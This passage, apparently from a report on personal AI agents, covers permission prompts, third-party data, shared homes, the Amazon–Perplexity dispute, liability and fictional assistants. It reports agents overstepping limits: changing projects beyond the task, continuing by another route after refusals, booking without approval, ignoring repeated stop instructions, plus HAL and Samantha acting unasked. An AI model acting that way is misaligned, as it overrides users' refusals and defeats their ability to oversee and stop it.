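
"Ask" was an understandable choice because the categories were so broad. A rule of "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride the user wanted. Yan suggests the assistant could propose narrower rules. After several approved messages to the same person, it might offer to send that person future messages without asking, but keep asking about new recipients. For actions the user can undo, it could show a short countdown with a cancel button.

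Even a rule that an assistant must never take a certain kind of action depends on software correctly identifying what each tool does. Yan built a separate program that used a language model to sort tools by their descriptions, for example into those that delete and those that send. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to block 14 percent of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the tools outside it.

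### Intent, reversibility and later review

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use coding agents and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. Their actual behaviour may differ from what they reported.

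Their answers support the distinction between permission and authorisation. Two-thirds of the participants were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. The agent had permission to change those projects, so a prompt reading only "Allow access to this folder?" could not have prevented the problem.

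Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Someone who accepts the same request 20 times may be tired or late for a meeting. An assistant that learns from those clicks could turn a bad habit into a standing permission. The narrower rules Yan suggests carry the same risk, although the user would at least have to confirm each new one.

Practitioners cared whether they could undo an action. In the survey, 69 percent were less likely to let an agent delete files, but interviewees worried less when they had a backup. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether an action is reversible and how to reverse it. A personal assistant could say "You can restore this email for 30 days" or "You can't take this message back once I send it."

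Approval is only one way people oversee agents. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found four: setting limits in advance, planning together, watching the agent work and reviewing the result. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52 percent checked the agent's work after it finished, and 58 percent wanted lasting records of what it did. Reviewing work afterward suits code because programmers can usually restore the previous version. It would also suit a shopping list or a draft itinerary, but it comes too late for a payment or an address sent to a stranger.

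A refusal can also block less than the user intends. After one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. He could not tell whether the new route respected his refusals. Users often want an agent to find another way, and Anthropic's check depends on the agent doing so. But if someone refuses to let an assistant phone her sister, she may not want it to send a text instead. Salerno and colleagues recommend giving users separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach.

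## Other people, employers and companies the assistant deals with

In late 2026 the social network X stopped training AI models on some of the data collected by its assistant, Grok Bot. The data concerned people who had not chosen to use Grok Bot but had sent something to one of its users. An assistant also affects the user's employer, the people who live with the user and the companies whose websites it visits, and their wishes can conflict with the user's.

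### The Grok Bot case

Suppose Lena sends holiday photos to her friend Max, who has connected Grok Bot to his messages. The photos are third-party data, meaning personal information about Lena that reaches the company behind the agent through someone else. The term also covers personal information the agent finds on the web. UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data* reports that Grok Bot began collecting third-party data for training in late October.

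Ireland's Data Protection Commission objected. The Insider's *Ирландский регулятор заставил компанию Илона Маска перестать обучать ИИ* notes that the Commission has unusual influence because it supervises companies with their European headquarters in Ireland, including X, Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Commissioner Dale Sunderland told Politico Europe that the Commission had raised serious concerns over several weeks and asked X to suspend the processing, and that X had confirmed doing so.

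X agreed to stop using the data for training, but Grok Bot can continue to operate. It can still look at Lena's photos, for example, if Max asks it to sort them into an album. Sunderland said that regulators must examine what companies do with the data afterwards, but that the operation of agents was not the problem. Gerke explains in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* that a user who gives an agent material for a task does not authorise the use of the personal data in it for training.

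The published accounts of Sunderland's remarks don't cite a specific article of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The problem is probably that the GDPR requires a legal basis for each use of personal data, and Max can't consent on Lena's behalf. X could instead claim a "legitimate interest" in improving its models, but it would have to show that it needs the data and that Lena's rights don't outweigh its interest. In 2024 the Data Protection Commission asked the board of European regulators whether companies can rely on legitimate interest for training, and how this applies to third-party data. The board answered that December that they sometimes can, depending partly on what people could reasonably expect. Someone who sends beach photos to a friend probably doesn't expect a company to train a model on them.

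In an earlier, similar dispute, X agreed to suspend its processing of personal data after the Data Protection Commission made an urgent application to Ireland's High Court (Data Protection Commission, 2024). That case concerned public posts by X's European users, as does an inquiry the Commission opened in April 2025 (Data Protection Commission, 2025). But Lena's photos were never public, and she may not have an X account whose settings she could change.

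The suspension does not settle whether the training was lawful, whether X may resume it, or what should happen to any model already trained on the data. The Commission is still talking to X about what happened, and to another technology company, which it has not named, about similar plans.

Separating Max's data from Lena's would be difficult because almost every email thread contains other people's words, and Max may repeat facts about Lena in his own messages. A company could avoid the problem by not training on any data from connected accounts. Anthropic has promised this for its Gmail, Drive and Calendar connectors, according to TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*.

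### When several people share a home

Lena at least chose to send her photos, whereas a person who lives with an assistant can end up in its records by walking past a camera. That person may also depend on the assistant to open the front door, even if they have no login.

In many homes, the person who installs the devices ends up controlling them. *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) studied 18 people in shared smart homes, most of whom had led their household's adoption of the technology. These people had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing the devices. Participants reported few privacy concerns among the other residents, but the study drew mainly on the accounts of the people in charge.

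People want finer control over access to household devices than a choice between full access and none. He, Golla and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things*, asked 425 people who should be able to use which functions of these devices. The answers varied sharply between functions of the same device and between types of user, such as a spouse, a child or a babysitter. Some also depended on the time of day or on where people were. A parent might let a babysitter unlock the door on Friday evening but not erase the record of who came in.

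People who trust the others in their household may not bother with such controls. If that trust breaks down, the account holder's power can become dangerous. In 2018 Nellie Bowles reported in The New York Times on abusers who used thermostats, locks and cameras to frighten their partners. One woman said the code for her front door changed every day. A general-purpose assistant could make such abuse easier, since one instruction could cover the lock, the cameras and a shared calendar.

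When two residents disagree, an assistant should decide whose instructions to follow based on what those instructions affect. Always following the account holder is easy to program, but it gives one adult authority over another because of who set up the app. The table gives one possible set of rules.

| Instruction | Who can give it | What to do if residents disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Read or answer a person's messages | Only that person | Refuse the other resident |
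| Change the heating in a shared room | Any resident, within limits they have agreed | Keep the last agreed setting and tell both |
| Let in a visitor | Any resident | Tell everyone at home before the visit |
| Record sound or video indoors | All the adults who live there | Leave the recording off |
| Remove a resident's access to the door | Nobody by a voice command alone | Keep the current access while the people settle it |

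Suppose Ruth's partner works nights and is asleep when the boiler engineer arrives. Ruth is entitled to have the boiler repaired, so her partner shouldn't be able to stop the visit by ignoring a message. But he should know in advance that a stranger will be in the kitchen. In the earlier version of the errand, the assistant only told Ruth when somebody used the door code.

The case in the last row is the hardest. If the account holder could remove anyone at once, an abuser could lock a partner out. But if every resident had to agree to a removal, someone who had just made a violent partner leave could not change the lock. The assistant can't tell which situation it is in, and either person might lie to it. It could keep a log that every adult resident can read, make sure the door always opens from the inside, and direct urgent cases to a person who can check documents such as a court order.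 Those checks would still be too slow for someone in immediate danger, who may need a locksmith or a lock that the assistant doesn't control.

Children and carers need different rules. Parents can reasonably set limits on a ten-year-old's purchases, but a sixteen-year-old has a stronger claim to private messages. A carer may need to enter the home every morning without seeing the rest of the family's calendar. When people disagree about the bedroom or routine of the person receiving care, that person's wishes should normally come before those of the carer or the adult child who pays for the system. Visitors can't be expected to learn these rules, so the host has to tell them about microphones and cameras.

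### Private and work data in one assistant

For Ruth's errand, her assistant used her private email and work calendar. Afterwards, it might save a note such as "Moved Thursday's meeting because of the boiler. The client is unhappy about the price." If the assistant is Ruth's own, her employer's confidential information would then be in an account that the employer can't inspect. If the assistant belongs to her employer, a note about her home would be in the company's records, perhaps next to one about a doctor's appointment.

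Mixed records also cause trouble later. If Ruth agrees a price through her private assistant and the client sues, the only full record may be in her personal account. Her company may have a duty to preserve that record, but she may have deleted it in an ordinary cleanup. When she changes jobs, the assistant should lose access to the client's details but keep her dentist's number, and the two may be in the same memory.

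Employers have begun to gain some control over what assistants do in work accounts. Claude can now send email through Gmail, but it asks for approval by default. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator decides whether members may turn that approval off. Requiring approval protects clients from unseen mistakes and employees from blame for messages they never read. One person responding to the announcement feared that Claude could reveal his costs or another client's intellectual property. If he read the approval prompt, he would have a chance to catch such a disclosure.

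Employees may also bring their own assistants. The analyst who wrote Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* considered installing OpenClaw and decided that nothing in his private life justified giving it so much access. At work, though, he could think of dozens of uses, starting with his email. He expects other employees to feel the same temptation, and recommends that companies:

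- say clearly whether staff may connect personal agents to work accounts;
- run any approved trial on a separate device or virtual machine, with its own restricted account instead of an employee's full one;
- require human approval before an agent emails outsiders, deletes data or opens sensitive client information;
- give enthusiasts a safe way to experiment, since they will do it anyway.

This is sensible advice for protecting a company. A separate account also shows whether Ruth or the agent sent a message. But Forrester's article is for security managers and contains little about the employee's privacy. For instance, Forrester advises companies to look for AI traffic from unexpected machines. The same monitoring could expose an employee who asked a private assistant about an illness during lunch, even if the company saw only that she had used one.

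An assistant's log can reveal more about an employee than her inbox does. It may include a resignation letter she drafted but never sent, or the questions she asked before reporting a manager. Someone who opened the log to investigate one misdirected email could see these too.

Courts in Europe and the United States have recognised some right to privacy at work. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer read messages that an engineer sent to his fiancée and brother from an account meant for clients. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they had not established whether the employer had warned him about the extent of the monitoring. The company's ban on private use did not remove his right to privacy altogether. In *Stengart v. Loving Care* (2010), New Jersey's highest court protected emails that an employee sent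 to her lawyer through a personal account on a company laptop. But US employers generally have more freedom to monitor their own systems than European ones, so an American employee shouldn't assume that a work assistant is private.

Neither case involved an AI assistant, but both suggest that owning the equipment doesn't entitle an employer to read everything on it. An employer has a good reason to check what an assistant sent from a work account, especially after a complaint, but a much weaker reason to read the employee's private conversations with the assistant. Employees should know beforehand what the log contains, who can open it and why.

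The simplest arrangement is two assistants with separate memories and logs. They could share when Ruth is busy but not why. The private assistant could then book the engineer, but Ruth would have to ask the work assistant to move the client meeting. This takes one more message and prevents most of the problems above.

### Amazon against Muse and Perplexity

Some banks and retailers block agents because of the risks, The Straits Times reports. Amazon has taken the strongest public action. On September 20, 2026, it blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, from its shop after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the assistant. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported the block that night. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon got a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions they had accepted.

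*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages and show people products that don't fit their shopping history. Amazon also says Muse doesn't identify itself, collects account data and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can't see the passwords it uses, but that doesn't answer Amazon's objection to storing them.

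Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It won a temporary ban in March 2026.

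On August 4, the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the ban. The decision depended on how Comet works, which Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes:

1. The user asks the assistant to find or buy something on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
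3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The user's browser follows them and communicates with Amazon.

Because Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's directly, the court found that the user had accessed Amazon with the help of a tool. It added that a more independent agent, or one with a more direct connection, might lead to a different result. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that the court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. On September 10, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban.

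Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on November 20, the trial judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). By December 1 the judge had dismissed some claims and let those about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). No court has yet made a final ruling on whether Perplexity broke the law.

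The appeals court's reasoning may not help Meta much. Muse can browse from a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so Meta's own computers may contact Amazon directly. Claude Duet and OpenAI's dots also use cloud computers. Amazon has not sued Meta, and Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that the two companies were still talking.

### May a user choose any helper?

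Perplexity argues, in its dispute with Amazon, that people have a right to choose their own AI. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's claim that Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. The argument for choice has some force, because a customer may ask a friend to order a kettle from her account, and Amazon would hardly notice. Someone with poor eyesight or an injured hand may need such help for every order. The appeals court was also sympathetic. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's warning that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

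Unlike a friend, an AI agent can shop for ten million people at once and keep their passwords in one company's cloud. If it orders the wrong item, Amazon may have to handle the return. And if it looks like an ordinary browser, Amazon can't tell a customer's helper from a thief who has her password. These are reasons for an agent to identify itself, but they don't show that Amazon should be free to refuse every agent that does, especially as Amazon sells through shopping agents of its own. Amazon says its agent for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

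Requiring agents to identify themselves without giving them a right of access could leave users worse off, since a shop can more easily block an agent that identifies itself than one that is disguised. EU payment law combines identification with a right of access. A bank's customer can let a licensed outside service read her account or start a payment, and the service must identify itself. The bank can refuse access only for good reasons, such as suspected fraud. A similar rule for shops could require agents to identify themselves and require shops to accept those that meet security standards. This rule would be harder to justify for small shops, which may not have staff to deal with faulty orders.

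The court's reasoning also creates a risk for users. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the user may also be the one who breaks its terms. In its message to Muse's customers, Amazon reminds them that they agreed to those terms, so they could conceivably lose their accounts for using an assistant that Meta told them was safe.

Users may also need protection from the assistant they choose. In a proposed class action filed in November, Comet users allege that the browser collected their browsing histories even after they had opted out (Kim, 2026, *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says*). No court has ruled on the claim.

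### Marking an app as off-limits

Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wants app developers to have a consistent technical way to mark their apps as off-limits to agents. She made the proposal after Reuters and its partners showed that Muse could read Signal messages. AI companies would have to respect the mark, and Apple, Google and other makers of operating systems would enforce it.

Enforcement matters because an agent can ignore a request. If Signal carried such a mark on an Android phone, Android could leave Signal's notifications out of those it gives Muse, and the Signal window could appear blank in Muse's screenshots. Signal already does something similar on Windows, where in 2025 it began using a copyright-protection feature to keep its messages out of Recall, a Microsoft tool that takes regular screenshots. Signal let users turn this protection off, partly because it can interfere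 with software for people with disabilities.

The mark would help people like the Meta employee's sister, but it would also limit the recipient. A blind user may want an assistant to read her messages aloud, and the sender could hardly object if a human helper did so. An exception for the recipient would restore her choice but weaken the promise to the sender. One compromise is to let an assistant read a marked message when the recipient asks for it, but never during background checks, and to bar it from saving the contents.

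Amazon would presumably want to use such a mark too. If any app could use it for any reason, shops could exclude assistants that compare prices, and banks could exclude those that find better accounts. Signal has a stronger reason to use it, because the mark would protect a third party's private messages. A rule could limit the mark to private communications and similarly sensitive information, but someone would then have to decide which apps qualify.

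### Who answers for a mistake

Muse's terms hold users responsible for what it does. The terms are a contract between Meta and the user, so they can't take away the rights of people who never accepted them, such as the sister or Usman, the buyer who travelled to collect the keyboard. They also don't specify whether the user must pay for something that Muse bought without asking.

In the United States, a user probably must honour a booking that her assistant made without her approval. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed their actions. A host who receives the booking from the user's account cannot know that she did not approve it. EU countries apply their own contract law, but a seller there could also reasonably rely on an order like this.

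European shoppers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days. However, the rule excludes accommodation booked for particular dates, so it would not have helped the Meta employee whose assistant reportedly booked a non-refundable Airbnb. Shoppers in the United States have no general right to cancel online purchases.

Protection against unauthorised payments may not help either. Banks in the EU and the United States must often refund payments that a customer did not authorise, but these rules mainly address thieves, not a helper whom the customer let into her account. Under US rules, if a customer gives someone the means to make payments, the bank can generally treat that person's payments as authorised until she tells the bank that they no longer are. How this applies to an assistant is uncertain, because an assistant is not a person.

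The user might then try to recover the money from the assistant's maker. The table compares some possible claims.

| What the assistant did | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Booked a room without approval | A claim under state consumer law, if the company misdescribed its safeguards | A claim that the service did not work as promised, with compensation left mostly to national law |
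| Permanently deleted private emails | A contract or negligence claim, which the terms may limit | A product-liability claim, if a defect caused the loss |
| Revealed a friend's private message | Depends on state privacy law and on who consented | A complaint or a claim for compensation under the GDPR |

EU law gives users more protection from one-sided terms. A standard term does not bind consumers if it unfairly creates a significant imbalance to their disadvantage, so a European court might reject one that made them pay for every fault in the software. EU rules on digital services also cover services that users get in exchange for personal data instead of money. But the usual remedies under those rules are a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract, and a lower price doesn't help a user whose assistant was free.

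The EU's new product-liability law treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, but not a purely financial loss such as the Airbnb bill. If OpenClaw had permanently destroyed private emails because of a defect, their owner might have a claim. Her claim would be much weaker if the emails were still in the trash and she could restore them.

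American users depend more on the company's terms and on state law. A company that promises to ask before every purchase and then doesn't may have deceived its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue such cases. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The court would still have to decide whether the company, the user or both were at fault.

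In Europe, third parties' clearest claims come from data-protection law. The GDPR generally doesn't apply to someone who uses an assistant for purely private purposes, so Lena would have no GDPR claim against Max for letting Grok Bot sort her photos. That exemption doesn't cover X when it uses the photos for training, and it doesn't cover businesses. Dana's print shop would be responsible for her customers' data even if Duet mishandled it, though she might have a claim against Anthropic. The United States has no equivalent federal law, and some states' privacy laws exempt small firms like hers.

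### Whether the EU AI Act requires human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight, and much of it would suit a personal assistant. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it automatically, override its decisions and stop it safely. The ability to stop it safely would have helped Yue, who had to run to her computer to stop OpenClaw.

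But the duty applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or the safety of certain products. An assistant that answers email and books repairs is not in that class. The same assistant could be classed as high-risk if its provider intended it for choosing job applicants or evaluating employees. An employer who used it that way would then have to assign trained people to oversee it. People who use a system for private, non-professional purposes don't have this duty.

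Article 50 of the Act is more relevant to the keyboard sale. It requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Usman thought he was writing to Robb. The sale took place in Canada, where the Act doesn't apply, but such a notice could have prompted him to ask whether Robb himself would be at home.

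## Assistants in fiction as design goals

Laws such as the EU AI Act limit what an assistant may do, but they don't describe what a good one would be like. Designers have often described their ideal assistant by naming a character from film or television. Fiction may also influence assistants unintentionally, because language models learn from text that includes stories about AI.

### From a character to a specification

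Apple's 1987 short film *Knowledge Navigator* shows a professor talking to a folding tablet, on which an assistant in a bow tie reads out his messages and appointments. When he asks for new research articles, the assistant checks whether he wants only journal articles. It then phones a colleague for him, finds that she isn't available and, without being asked, leaves a message that he called.

Apple made the film for a speech by its chief executive, John Sculley. Although it was publicity, it was detailed enough to work as a specification, showing what the user says, how the assistant replies and which information the assistant needs. The film also drew on fiction. Hugh Dubberly, who wrote it with Doris Mitsch, later recalled that they prepared by reading William Gibson's *Neuromancer* and Vernor Vinge's *True Names*.

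Amazon executives, including David Limp, who ran the company's devices business, said the computer in *Star Trek* inspired Alexa and the Echo speaker. In 2017 Amazon let Echo owners choose "Computer" as the wake word, which is how the ship's crew addresses the computer in the show.

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, an assistant he knows only as a voice. When OpenAI presented a more natural voice for ChatGPT in May 2024, Sam Altman posted the single word "her". Scarlett Johansson, who voiced Samantha, said Altman had asked her in September 2023 to provide a voice for ChatGPT and that she had declined. OpenAI denied imitating her but withdrew one of its voices after she complained.

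Altman again cited fiction at the launch of OpenAI's dots, saying they were "inspired by the cool versions of what we all watched in movies growing up", according to CBS News. He named no film, and in the same speech he compared delegating work to a dot with delegating it to an engineer or a chief of staff.

Remarks like these are weak evidence that a film shaped a product, because they come from people with something to sell, and a familiar character makes a new product easier to explain. Johansson's account is stronger evidence because it describes a request made before the launch, though it concerns only the voice. Designers could also have drawn on sources outside fiction. Bell Labs had a machine that recognised spoken digits in 1952, 14 years before *Star Trek* began, and people had secretaries and butlers long before that.

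### Zuckerberg's home system

Mark Zuckerberg's case is better documented because he announced his goal before he started. In *Zuckerberg Facebook post about Announcing the 2016 Personal Challenge* (2016), dated January 3, he set himself the task of building a simple AI for his home, modelled on JARVIS, the program that runs Tony Stark's house and armoured suit in the *Iron Man* films. World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg's 2016 resolution* (2016) adds that he was a fan of Amazon's Echo and planned to start with existing smart-home technology. His own Jarvis was running by December 19, according to *Zuckerberg builds software butler for his home* (2016).

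*Mark Zuckerberg Introduces His Smart Butler, Jarvis, to the World* describes how Zuckerberg built Jarvis in about 100 hours. Jarvis could control the lights, temperature, music, appliances and security, and he could reach it by text or voice.

Connecting the devices was much harder than he had expected. The lights, thermostat and doors used one system, the music another, and the television and camera had their own. He had to work out how to send commands to some of them himself. Most appliances had no internet connection. He wanted to make toast remotely, but he couldn't push the bread down in a modern toaster while the power was off, so he found one from the 1950s and attached it to a connected switch.

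Jarvis at first looked for keywords such as "bedroom", "lights" and "on". Then Zuckerberg had to teach it that his family used "living room" and "family room" for the same place, and that "my office" meant one room when he said it and another when his wife, Priscilla, did. If someone asked for a song without naming a room, Jarvis might play it loudly where the couple's daughter Max was napping. Music requests were harder still. "Play someone like you" is a request for an Adele song, "play someone like adele" for a similar artist, and "play some adele" for a selection of her songs.

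The front door had a more careful design. Cameras filmed it from several angles, and software detected faces and tried to identify them. Jarvis let in only people it recognized who were also on a list of those Zuckerberg was expecting, and then told him they had arrived. The list limited entry by purpose as well as identity, so a friend who turned up unannounced would stay outside. A code for one visit would limit entry in much the same way for Ruth's boiler engineer.

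Zuckerberg thought that even another 1,000 hours of work would probably not have produced a system that could learn completely new skills on its own. General-purpose assistants have since partly overcome that limit, because they can attempt errands that nobody programmed in advance. They still have difficulty working out which room "my office" refers to, since that depends on who is speaking.

His account is limited because it comes from one wealthy programmer with access to Facebook's internal tools, and the 100 hours exclude the work that went into those tools. He also promotes Messenger, Facebook's chat service, as a good way to talk to such systems. But he reports enough failures to make the account more useful than a launch speech.

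### What designers borrow

A film presents its assistant as a single character, but designers can copy some of its traits and leave out others.

Zuckerberg texted his assistant more than he expected, mainly because texting disturbed the people around him less than speaking. He also preferred to receive messages as text, which he could read when he chose. Speech was faster for quick commands. Assistants in films have to speak partly because audiences would not enjoy watching someone type.

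**One assistant for everything.** Stark uses JARVIS for engineering, flying and running his house. Zuckerberg's Jarvis did much less. The tasks he described did not include managing his email or spending his money, so it was closer to a smart-home controller with a good camera than to Muse or dots. Giving one character all the work keeps a film's cast small, but a real assistant needs access to another account for each new area of work.

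The fictional JARVIS is always available, answering Stark wherever he is. For his own assistant, also called Jarvis, Zuckerberg built an app that listened continuously, and he considered leaving phones running it around the house. But he found that he often wanted Jarvis when he was out, so a phone suited him better than a device fixed in one room.

**Anticipation.** Zuckerberg liked being able to say "play me some music" and let Jarvis choose based on his listening history. Jarvis could also start music or a Mandarin lesson when a camera showed that his daughter Max was awake. Zuckerberg had chosen these actions in advance, so they were closer to routines than to the initiative Samantha shows in *Her*.

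**A loyal and witty manner.** After giving Jarvis a voice, Zuckerberg wanted it to be funnier. He taught it to choose a family member for the others to tickle, and to tell his wife, Priscilla, that it was afraid it couldn't do something, a line adapted from the murderous computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He noticed that people attribute more emotional depth to a system they can talk to. A friendly manner can therefore increase trust without making the system more reliable. Loyalty is harder to copy, because a commercial assistant also serves the company that runs it.

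Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay describes a much more intimate assistant. *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the agent monitors Zuckerberg's sleep and gives him feedback as he trains. When he bakes with his daughter at weekends, it plans recipes, orders the ingredients and makes suggestions as they work. Compared with Jarvis, it is present for more of his life, anticipates more and can also buy things.

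Osmonbekov's report mentions no fictional model, and the change can be explained without one, since Zuckerberg had ten more years of experience and his company now sells glasses that he presents as a way to talk to such an agent. Sherry Turkle, an MIT researcher who studies people's relationships with technology, objected that the agent would take over things people savour. Her objection applies well to an assistant that talks while someone bakes, but less well to one that orders the flour.

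### How the crew talks to the computer

If designers want to build a *Star Trek* computer, it matters whether the original was a conversational partner or a command system. *Tea, Earl Grey, Hot* (Axtell and Munteanu, 2021) examined *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which ran from 1987 to 1994.

The University of Toronto paper *Tea, Earl Grey, hot!* reports that Benett Axtell read transcripts containing 69,355 lines of dialogue and found 1,372 exchanges with the ship's computers. She sorted them into commands, questions, statements, passwords, wake words, comments and conversation. A later design study, *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces* (2025), gives the number of interactions as 587. The lower figure may be a count of whole interactions rather than their parts.

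About 95 percent of the interactions were brief and functional. A crew member steps into the lift and says "Deck Five", without "please" or "thank you", and the lift starts moving, often without a spoken answer from the computer. The short command works because the computer can detect where the speaker is. Jarvis lacked this information when it played music in the wrong room.

Axtell and Munteanu's results suggest that the crew treats the ship's computer mostly as a command system, and that Alexa was closer to this model before Amazon made it more conversational. Axtell found that the crew and Alexa users wanted similar things, such as entertainment and control of their surroundings. The large difference was in analysis, since the ship's computer could examine an unknown life form.

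However, a script is not a record of real use. Writers keep commands short so that scenes move quickly, and they decide whether the computer understands. The study shows what a popular programme presented as ideal, but people at home might want something else. Short commands also don't suit some jobs, such as getting a boiler repaired.

### Four scenes and the five questions

The questions about reach, initiative, limits, other people and reversibility also apply to fictional assistants. The table covers one scene for each of four characters.

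| Scene | What can it reach? | What does it do unasked? | What stops it? | Who else is affected? | Can the action be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The *Enterprise* computer starts a self-destruct countdown ("Where Silence Has Lease", 1988) | The whole ship | Nothing. Picard orders the countdown | Picard and his first officer must both agree to start or cancel it | More than a thousand people aboard | Until the countdown ends |
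| JARVIS helps Stark test a flying suit (*Iron Man*, 2008) | The suit and Stark's house | Warns him that ice is building up | Nothing. Stark tells it to keep going and it does | People below | Stark recovers just before he hits the ground |
| Samantha sends Theodore's letters to a publisher (*Her*) | His email and files | Chooses the letters and sends them | Nothing | The people he wrote the letters for | He can refuse the book, but the publisher has read them |
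| HAL refuses to open the doors (*2001*, 1968) | Doors, life support and communications | Acts against the crew to protect the mission | An astronaut gets in through an airlock and disconnects it | The rest of the crew, whom it kills | No |

Samantha's action looks generous because the publisher loves the letters and Theodore is delighted. But Theodore writes personal letters for other people for a living, so the collection contains details of his customers' private lives, and nobody asks their permission. If a husband recognised his own anniversary letter in a bookshop, the scene would look much more like the complaints about Muse.

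Samantha is more careful earlier in the film. She asks whether she may look through Theodore's hard drive, suggests keeping about 86 of several thousand old emails, and waits for him to agree before deleting the rest. She later sends his work to a stranger without asking him.

JARVIS warns Stark and then obeys him, which respects Stark's right to risk his own life. This approach would work less well if a user asked an assistant to pay a fraudster, because the user may not believe the warning, or to send a message revealing a friend's secret, because the harm would fall on the friend.

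An assistant's refusal can protect people, as Claude Duet's ban on bank transfers does, although HAL has made refusal look sinister. Duet's user has other ways to move her money, whereas HAL controls the door the astronaut needs to survive. HAL's shutdown resembles Summer Yue's run to her Mac mini, since both people had to reach the machine after repeated instructions had no effect.

### What the stories leave out

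Stories usually don't show users setting an assistant's permissions, which would be dull to watch. In *Her*, Theodore answers a few personal questions before Samantha starts, including one about his mother, but nobody asks him which messages she may send or how much she may spend. *Star Trek* is a partial exception, since some commands require passwords or the agreement of two officers.

Fictional assistants also rarely make routine errors, such as confusing the family room with the living room, because their mistakes usually serve the plot. HAL's wrong report of a faulty part leads to the deaths on the ship. *Iron Man 3* (2013) has an error closer to ordinary life, when Stark calls his suit in his sleep and it grabs his partner, Pepper.

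Other people's consent gets even less attention. Anyone aboard the *Enterprise* can usually ask the computer where a colleague is, and it answers without telling the colleague. The audience accepts this because the crew trust one another and somebody is often in danger. In a shared home, the same function could help an abuser track a partner.

Nobody in these stories worries much about cost, either. Stark is a billionaire, and Picard doesn't pay for what he orders. But when OpenAI launched dots, individual users needed a Pro subscription, which started at $100 a month.

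Defenders of fiction can reply that it supplies warnings as well as goals. In *Her*, Samantha tells Theodore that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them, and at the end of the film she leaves. Her departure suggests that a charming voice doesn't guarantee loyalty. *2001* is a strong argument for an off switch that the machine doesn't control.

Fiction also gives designers a shared language. *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces* describes a voice system with four manners: a genie for commands, the *Star Trek* computer for information, an admirer for social talk and a search engine for error recovery. *A 'Canny' Approach to Spoken Language Interfaces* (2019) also recommends fictional characters as inspiration for machine voices, but argues that a system's voice should match its appearance, behaviour and abilities. A voice like Samantha's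 would mislead people about a system that could only set timers.

References to fictional assistants are most useful when a team says which trait it means. "Like *Star Trek*" could mean an assistant that discusses everything or one that silently operates a lift. Stories have also prepared people much better for a machine that rebels than for one that sends an address to a buyer because an old permission allows it.

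### Stories as training text

Fiction can also influence an assistant through the text its model learns from. In *Enterprise to Computer*, Jena, Vashisht and colleagues (2017) deliberately trained part of a chatbot on *Star Trek* dialogue so that it would imitate the programme's style. Today's models learn from far larger collections of text that mix fiction about AI with other writing.

Language models learn about characters from novels. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compared two versions of BERT, an older language model, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on both Wikipedia and fiction. Tests on novels left out of the training showed that much of what fiction added was knowledge about characters. That doesn't mean a model behaves like those characters.

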